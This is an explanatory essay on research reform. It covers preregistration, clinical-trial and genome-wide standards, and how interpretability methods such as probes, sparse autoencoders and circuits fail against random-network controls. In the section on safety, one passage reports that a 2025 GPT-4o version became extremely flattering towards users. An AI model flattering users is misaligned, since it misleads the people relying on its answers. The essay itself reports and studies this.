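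The retraction leaves reformers without what had looked like their best direct evidence that preregistration and the practices around it raise replication rates, though it doesn't mean that the 16 effects are false. Outside critics could audit the claims because the project's dated files were public, but the audit took them months, and 17 authors and the journal's reviewers had let the false statement through.

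### Time, costly topics and surprises

Preregistration takes work, though reformers disagree about how much it should take. Simonsohn wants plans short enough that people will read them beside the article. The plan for the 300-study assessment was 6,247 words long, which Simonsohn notes is about 1,000 words longer than "False-Positive Psychology." Researchers who submit Registered Reports also have to wait for reviewers before they can collect data. Ordinary preregistration doesn't seem to slow publication once an article is finished. In the matched comparison, preregistered studies took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance, and the others took 269.

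Recruiting more participants is often a bigger expense, and it varies between fields. A personality researcher can send a questionnaire to hundreds of people online, but in a memory experiment each participant may have to study a long series of pictures and return another day for a test. Bogdan found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values, and that a preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics could explain about two-thirds of this. If journals reward strong p-values without allowing for cost, they may push psychologists towards questions that are cheap to study. Economists have a similar worry about topics that don't suit a clean design. Bogdan proposes giving expensive fields more support, and points out that their results have also become stronger.

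The fear that fixed plans discourage discovery applies most to Registered Reports. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses.

Reviewers don't seem to find Registered Reports dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports as much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. The study answers only part of the objection, since a comparison of finished articles can't reveal ideas that researchers dropped because they were hard to plan in advance.

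### False assurance

A preregistration badge can make readers trust a study more than they should. In the matched comparison, preregistered articles got more citations (18 on average, against 15) and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. That could reflect better work or more fashionable topics, but researchers may also gain from a preregistration even if nobody reads it. Claesen and colleagues doubt that many people read preregistrations, and they recommend that journals ask reviewers to compare each article with its plan.

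Hullman used to think open-science practices did some good, or at least no harm. After the Protzko investigation, she came to think the way reformers promote them is unhelpful, because it suggests that a few simple rituals can produce solid science. The usual reply, as Gelman summarises it, is that preregistration is a specific tool for specific problems and nobody promised it would fix everything. He accepts this but thinks many people are still confused about it.

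### Whether weak theory is the deeper fault

Some critics think that reformers fixed the wrong problem, because a psychologist can preregister every detail of an experiment without making the idea behind it any more precise. For example, the claim that reminders of old age make people walk more slowly doesn't specify which reminders should work, on whom, or by how much. Its supporters can explain a failed experiment by saying that the reminders were too weak, and several other explanations may fit a successful one equally well.

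Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that researchers can learn about a theory from a statistical test only if the theory implies a definite prediction. When a theory only weakly implies the prediction being tested, better control of false positives does little to improve the theory. They also saw little reason to expect that writing a plan would lead researchers to better theories.

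In *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), Devezer and colleagues criticised reformers for often treating rules of thumb as general truths. One such rule is that researchers must not use the same data both to form a hypothesis and to test it. Devezer and colleagues showed mathematically that using the data twice can be legitimate if the analysis properly accounts for the first use. They also showed that a false result can replicate reliably, for instance when every study shares the same faulty measure.

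*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) makes the related complaint that even if every finding in psychology replicated, the field might have only a longer list of unconnected results. The article still calls open-science reforms necessary and suggests Registered Reports as a way to work with psychologists' existing incentives.

The reformers' best answer is that p-hacking helps weak theories survive. Researchers can produce dozens of studies supporting a vague idea if they are free to search for a significant result each time, as Bem's experiments on precognition suggest. Gelman thinks preregistration helps indirectly, by making sloppy studies less likely to produce impressive results and so less tempting to run. That benefit depends on the plans being specific and on somebody checking them, so the undisclosed changes are a more serious problem than they first appear.

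Preregistration is also compatible with more exact theories. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* offers a preregistration template for cognitive models, which express a theory of memory or decision-making as equations. Researchers who use such a model must choose which version to fit and how to judge the fit, so they too have opportunities for p-hacking. A template can restrict those choices, but psychologists still have to come up with the model.

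## Two faster reforms: clinical trial registration and genome-wide studies

Medical researchers and human geneticists tightened their methods faster than psychologists did. In medicine, the editors of leading journals acted together and lawmakers followed. In genetics, a cheap way of measuring DNA became available, and researchers agreed on one standard of evidence for studies that used it.

### The paroxetine lawsuit

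In June 2004 the New York Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. The complaint accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" in concealing information from doctors about the drug's safety and effectiveness in children and adolescents with depression. According to CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant*, Spitzer alleged that the company had suppressed four studies with unfavourable results. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August without admitting wrongdoing.

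When some trials go unpublished, the published record can make a useless drug look effective, even if every published trial is sound. A doctor can't account for an unpublished trial without knowing that it took place.

### The editors' rule

That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced a remedy in *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004). All 11 member journals, including *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would refuse to consider a trial unless researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September that year to register. The editors didn't mention the lawsuit, so the timing only suggests that it influenced them.

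The rule worked because companies had to register trials at the start, before they knew which would turn out well. They therefore had to register every trial they might later want to publish in these journals. If a company then kept disappointing results to itself, anyone could see that a registered trial had gone unpublished. It also mattered that the editors acted together, because a single journal with this rule might have lost papers to its rivals, but few companies could do without all of these journals.

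The editors could also use an existing registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which was run by the US National Library of Medicine and was free, searchable and open to all. A 1997 law required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious diseases, but the editors still described registration as largely voluntary. Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov reported that the number of registered trials rose 73% between May and October 2005, from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

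Some companies had been filling in the forms with useless answers, such as "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged. In *Update on Trials Registration*, the editors De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) warned that such entries wouldn't count. They adopted the World Health Organization's list of 20 required items, including the target sample size and the primary outcome (the main result the trial was designed to measure). Researchers had to say when they would measure that outcome, as in "blood pressure at 12 months". The editors exempted early safety trials and agreed to judge exploratory studies case by case, because they accepted that compulsory registration might slow innovation.

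Editors have no hold over a company that doesn't want to publish, but the law does. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of most trials of drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. As Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains, the deadline is generally one year after the trial's primary completion date, whether the results are good or bad and whether or not the product reaches the market. This part of the reform was slow. The government issued the detailed rule only in 2016, and the law effectively came into force for trials due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

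### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether registration affected trial results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. The institute adopted registration early, so they divided the trials at 2000, five years before the editors' deadline.

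| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

Before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found a hint that this had raised the earlier success rate. Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to report those measures as the main result, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

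The data rule out some other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Earlier trials more often used intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. But the gap remains among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack. Of these, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

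Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't establish that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered, so Kaplan and Irvin had no unregistered trials from the same period for comparison. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running its trials. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public. Many of them probably registered after they had begun enrolling patients, so registration can't have constrained all their early decisions.

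### Switched outcomes

Registration lets readers detect a change of outcome, but only if they compare the article with the registry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

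Researchers broke that standard in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). They correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The 87% figure makes the problem sound worse than it was, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. It is more worrying that 13 of the 67 articles left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

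The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, although their editors had signed the 2004 statement. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer but adds little to the cost of a trial. Psychologists' undisclosed changes to their plans also went unnoticed because nobody had the job of looking for them.

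### Missing results

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, reported in April that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law still had no posted results. The FDA (2026) had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can also fine them, but it seldom issues even a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more formal notices in October.

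Compliance is also low in Europe. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, puts compliance with the legal deadline at 48% and reports that European regulators are planning new enforcement measures. This figure isn't comparable with the American one, because European sponsors could fail merely by omitting a lay summary, as Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. National regulators can impose penalties, but TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* indicates that none had yet fined a company.

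Commercial secrecy can't fully explain why trial results go unreported. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that for French trials completed in 2021, private sponsors made 69% of results available in registries within three years, compared with 21% for public sponsors. A university hospital with no drug to sell may see little reason to do the paperwork for reporting results.

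### Why candidate-gene studies failed

Geneticists had a different problem. They were publishing too many false discoveries. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s measuring DNA was expensive, so researchers ran candidate-gene studies, in which they picked a few genes that seemed biologically relevant and checked whether one version of a gene was more common among people with the illness.

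The favourite candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. The gene has a long and a short version. Early studies linked the short version to depression, but later results conflicted with theirs. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by proposing that the short version raised the risk mainly in people who had been through stressful events. By 2018 other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times.

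The idea was reasonable, but the studies were far too small. Across 103 studies of gene-environment interactions published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. The variant with the strongest signal in a later study of about 480,000 people raises the odds of depression by only about 4%. Detecting an effect that small would take about 34,100 people, even at the ordinary 5% significance level.

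When real effects are this hard to detect, most positive results will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate variant in 1,000 truly affects depression and that a typical study has a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. If researchers test 100,000 variants, 100 will have a real effect, and studies will detect 10 of those. Another 5% of the remaining 99,900, or about 5,000, will give a significant result by chance. Only about one positive result in 500 would be true.

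Selective publication hid the problem. In the same 103 studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant but only 27% of attempted replications were, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. A researcher whose gene showed no effect could also try another variant, another measure of depression or another kind of stress. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links with depression, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* noted that few research groups agreed.

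### A threshold for a million tests

By the mid-2000s, a cheap chip could read hundreds of thousands of genetic variants from one DNA sample. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test variants across the whole genome without first guessing which ones matter. At the usual 5% significance level, a million tests of variants with no effect would produce about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists needed a much stricter threshold.

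To set one, they had to know how many separate tests a genome-wide study involves. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so testing one partly tests the others. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives an estimate based on an international map of human variation. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which gives

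6,000 × 150 = 900,000

or roughly a million tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive across the whole study at about 5%, researchers divide 0.05 by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

At that threshold, the 99,900 irrelevant variants in the invented example above would produce an average of 0.005 false positives instead of 5,000.

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* calls the threshold somewhat conservative and credits it to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas, who proposed it before such studies were practical. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) estimated 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ from real British data, close enough to the agreed threshold that the choice between them rarely matters. Agreeing on a single number left researchers much less room to decide what counted as a discovery after seeing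 their results.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, a study needs about five times as many people at the stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05. Detecting the strongest depression variant would therefore need a study of about 170,000 people, far more than any single laboratory could recruit.

### Eighteen genes for depression

Genome-wide studies quickly replaced candidate-gene studies in much of human genetics, but *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* points out that early ones on depression also found little. Defenders of candidate genes could therefore argue that the new method was missing real effects. They said large studies measured depression crudely, ignored stress and left out some types of variant, including the one in the serotonin transporter gene.

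Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, designed a test to answer those objections. They identified 18 genes that researchers had each studied at least ten times for links with depression, and preregistered their main analyses. Their datasets covered 621,214 people in total. They used eight measures of depression, examined several kinds of trauma and hardship, and estimated the missing type of variant from neighbouring DNA. They set the significance threshold for the candidates at 0.05 divided by 16, the number of specific variants they tested, which is far easier to meet than 5 × 10⁻⁸.

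Just one variant passed, for one of the eight measures. Its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. None of the interactions with stress was significant. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes did. One of them, *DRD2*, was linked with depression in one dataset but not in the other.

Crude measurement couldn't explain these results. In simulations, the study could still have detected effects large enough for the older studies to detect, even if half of all the diagnoses had been decided by coin toss. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measures could detect a real influence.

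The team also checked the top 16 variants from an earlier genome-wide study in a separate sample. Three passed, which was within the range of two to seven that the team expected because the effects were so small. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, the senior author, said that depression is heritable but depends on a great many variants with tiny effects.

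Some researchers were still publishing candidate-gene studies of depression when Border and colleagues did their work. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still found studies of whether single genes change the effect of exercise on depression, and warned that these studies often combined modest samples with flexible analysis.

### Pooling the data

Geneticists obtained large enough samples by forming consortia of dozens of research groups, which analyse their data in the same way and combine the results. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium led the study of 480,000 people, which found 44 variants linked to depression. From 2008, the US National Institutes of Health expected researchers it funded to do genome-wide studies to deposit their data in a shared database. Leading genetics journals came to expect authors to confirm a new association in an independent sample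 before publication, and in 2012 *Behavior Genetics* set similar requirements for candidate-gene studies.

These rules reinforced the threshold, because a team that wanted to publish a discovery needed a second sample and usually had to get it from another team. Shared data also let outsiders check results themselves. Border and colleagues drew many of their participants from UK Biobank, which has gathered DNA and health information from about 500,000 people for scientists to use.

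### Large consortia, narrow samples and missing mechanisms

Consortia concentrate influence among the groups that control the largest collections, and a small laboratory can no longer make this kind of discovery alone. Access to the data is also incomplete. Border and colleagues couldn't test the serotonin transporter variant in the consortium's data because they couldn't get the raw DNA records for many of its samples.

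Most participants in genome-wide studies have European ancestry; in the late 2010s, about four-fifths did. Researchers often restrict an analysis to people of one ancestry because, if people with and without an illness differ in ancestry, any variant that is more common in one population will seem to be linked to the illness. No significance threshold can solve this identification problem. But genetic predictions built from European samples are less accurate for everyone else, and the million-test estimate also comes from Europeans. African populations are more genetically diverse, so covering their common variants takes more tests.

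A significant variant also explains very little by itself. It marks a region of the genome, and the variant that affects the trait may be a nearby one. Many of these regions lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, so it is often unclear which gene is involved. Candidate-gene researchers began with a proposed mechanism, although it was usually wrong. Geneticists now have many reliable associations, but finding the biology behind each one takes separate and much slower laboratory work.

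### What psychology lacked

The medical editors controlled journals that drug companies badly wanted to publish in, and they set one deadline for everyone. Psychology journals adopted new rules one at a time, so an author who disliked a journal's policy could submit elsewhere. Psychologists also had no equivalent of the 2007 law, because nobody needs a regulator's permission to promote a psychological theory. That law was weakly enforced, which suggests that the editors' threat to reject papers had more effect than the threat of fines.

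Geneticists could count the possible tests, and their measurements mean the same thing in every laboratory. Psychologists can't list every way to remind someone of old age, so they can't calculate a comparable significance threshold, and two teams that use different reminders can't simply pool their data. Ambitious geneticists also had a reason to switch to genome-wide studies, because larger samples brought more discoveries and more papers, whereas psychologists who preregister give up some of the freedom that makes positive results easy to find.

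## Interpretability research: findings that fail against controls

Interpretability researchers have better access to what they study than geneticists or psychologists do. They can read every number inside a network, change any part of it and run it again as often as they like, but many of their findings have still failed simple checks. A method that convincingly explains a trained network often produces an equally convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain.

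### What interpretability claims look like

A neural network turns an input, such as a photo or a prompt, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights to compute new numbers, which are the network's internal activity. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A large language model has billions of weights and nobody chose them individually, so researchers need indirect ways to find out what they do.

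Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. If a network labels a photo "dog" and the map highlights the dog instead of the grass, a researcher may conclude that the network recognised the animal.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. A researcher might record a language model's activity while it processes film reviews, then train a probe on that activity to tell positive reviews from negative ones. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the researcher may conclude that the model represents sentiment.

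The individual units in a network, called neurons, often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the network's activity into many components, few of them active at once. They hope that each component has one meaning, and they label a component, for example as "legal language", based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

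A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find one, they replace a component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and measure how much the answer changes. The components and connections with the largest effects make up the circuit.

### A dead salmon and random networks

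In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where activity was significantly related to the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each one. Some volumes will look active by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests, as geneticists do.

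The salmon was a null control, meaning the researchers ran their full analysis on a case known to lack the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks by using one with random weights, which has learned nothing. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

Saliency maps were an early case. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods gave maps that looked much the same. Adebayo's team compared this to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any training. A map that outlines a dog can look like evidence that the network found the dog, even though edge detection could trace a similar outline from the photo alone. Other methods passed the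 test, so researchers had a reason to prefer them.

Sparse autoencoders failed a similar test in 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues used them to find apparently meaningful components in language models with random weights. Common scores for rating these components were often similar for random and trained models, possibly because text already has a lot of structure and random layers preserve much of it. Some components from trained models did clearly reflect something the model had learned, so the result casts doubt on the usual scores more than on every component.

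### What a probe's score is worth

Suppose a probe for sentiment classifies 80% of reviews correctly when it reads a trained network. Guessing would get 50%, so the finding seems to be worth 30 percentage points. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and it gets 72%. Random layers scramble a review without destroying it, so a word like "awful" still leaves a recognisable trace. Of the 30 points, 22 are therefore available without any learning by the network:

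80 − 72 = 8 points

The finding is worth 8 points, not 30.

Those 8 points might still be luck, since some random networks suit the probe better than others. To check, the researcher can repeat the test on *B* randomised copies and count how many, *m*, do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

(1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

If 2 of 100 copies reach 80%, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. Even 20 copies are enough for a significant result if none reaches 80%, because 1/21 is just under 0.05.

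*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised copies each time. In the language model BERT, sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words.

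The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Earlier researchers had treated success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. Before any layer had processed the words, the model's representation of them already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The finding held up against its control, but the effect was much smaller than a comparison with guessing suggested.

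Even when a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, it may be detecting information in the network's activity that has no influence on its answers. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

### Comparisons with simple methods

A control can also be a simpler method for the same task. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with plain probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe on the model's raw activity was almost perfect, even for kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's components did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. In the same year Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders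 on more than 100 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage over simple methods.

These tests somewhat favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders might still be useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. But researchers adopted them on the assumption that neurons were too tangled to study directly, and newer work also casts doubt on that. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the components of a sparse autoencoder do. If so, researchers who want small circuits may not need to train a sparse autoencoder.

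### Circuits that depend on small choices

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether repeating a circuit search gives the same circuit. They used three standard tasks, including the Mary and John task and completing a range of years with a later year than the first. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion weights. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples and reran the whole search on each. They also reworded prompts and varied technical settings, such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

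Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits, partly because a connection's importance varies greatly between prompts, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Exact calculation is slow, so most searches use approximations, which add error. Researchers then keep only the connections with the highest scores, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether a connection is in the circuit.

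Méloux and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, would score 50/150, or 0.33. A low score is a serious problem for the claim that a particular circuit is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour. It matters less if the goal is only a smaller network that gives the same answers, because very different circuits may do that equally well. The models tested were small by today's standards, and circuits found in larger ones could be more or less stable.

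Peer review doesn't reliably catch such problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Both studied small networks trained to compute the result of two successive reorderings, such as two shuffles of five cards. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into families, such as all those that move the first card to third place. In 2025 a third team showed that each account was partly right, and that the two were hard to compare because the experiments used different methods. Specialists needed two years to settle this for a tiny network with a known task, so similar disagreements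 about large language models could last much longer.

### Why controls are not enough

A finding can pass every control tried so far even though other explanations fit the same observations. Researchers need identifiability, which means that the available observations fit only one candidate explanation. Economists face a similar problem when one correlation fits several causal stories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why interpretability findings often lack identifiability.

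Some interpretability findings fail against controls because of underspecification, which means that the data fit many explanations that make different predictions about new cases. This problem mostly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. For example, if the positive reviews in a dataset also tend to be longer, a probe meant to detect sentiment may be detecting length instead. It would do well on similar reviews and fail on long negative ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by restricting which explanations they allow, for example by using a simpler probe, but the simplest explanation isn't always the right one.

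Overdetermination, where several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour alone, mostly affects circuits. In a simple example, a network should output 1 whenever its input is 1. Components A and B both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them does. One researcher switches off B, finds that A is enough, and reports A as the circuit. Another switches off A and reports B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, neither could be smaller, and a comparison with random networks wouldn't help researchers choose between them.

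| Test, with an input of 1 | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each explanation fails one of the first two tests, and only "A or B" passes all three. More varied interventions can solve the problem, but a real model has too many combinations of components to test them all, and researchers don't know in advance which ones matter. Language models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable one part, other parts often compensate (the hydra effect). Exhaustive searches of very small networks have also found many incompatible circuits, even among those that were both accurate and as small as possible.

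Some researchers think that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that good enough methods will find it. They may be right, but they still need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### The case for interpretability

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field against people who dismiss it altogether. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Full access to the network is an advantage because it makes both the random-weight control and the A-and-B test possible, but it helps only if researchers run such tests.

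Potts's better argument is that interpretability has improved models. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for visualising image networks to design a classifier that beat the best existing ones. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of model. Such improvements are harder to fake than an attractive picture, though a partly wrong explanation can also inspire a good design.

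On safety, Potts concedes that interpretability "has not really come close to achieving this goal yet". In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or probe gave a warning or helped with the fix. To judge a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term.

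Later findings look more useful for safety. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. By measuring and changing these concepts, the researchers found reasoning and reactions that didn't appear in the model's output.

Interventions like these are better evidence than a plausible label, because the researcher makes a prediction that can fail. But they can also mislead, because some interventions activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output then changes as predicted even though the explanation of the network's usual behaviour is wrong.

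### Whether single neurons are meaningful

The field is arguing about one of its basic assumptions. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of that evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

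The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, and the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

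Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity separately, as two "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

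The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed between those two figures, so it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects a discovery about networks. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one function that was later extended, but a stricter judge might count two. The figure also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the judge considers. These choices are researcher degrees of freedom, as Cammarata largely acknowledges when he warns against treating the number as precise.

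Two groups soon published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper co-written by Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token (a word or part of a word). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text.

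That accuracy is less impressive for neurons that seldom fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. The judge will flag 95 passages that activate the neuron and 495 that don't, so only 16% of the passages it flags activate the neuron. It is also easier to distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text than from text on the same topic.

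Their other two tests are harder to pass by accident. In one, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the other, the team switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The simulation covered only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues say neurons have most of their influence.

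*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

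Some of this consistency is built in, because a neuron always adds the same pattern to the model's activity and only the size and sign change. Shone and Dunlap found that the pattern itself seldom mixes unrelated concepts. They also report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly relate to the fact, but a person would have to read all of them to follow the computation.

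The same difficulty appears in the first detailed reply to Goodfire's paper, published less than three weeks later. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had one clear function, nobody could follow 286,000 of them for each token without a lot of automated help.

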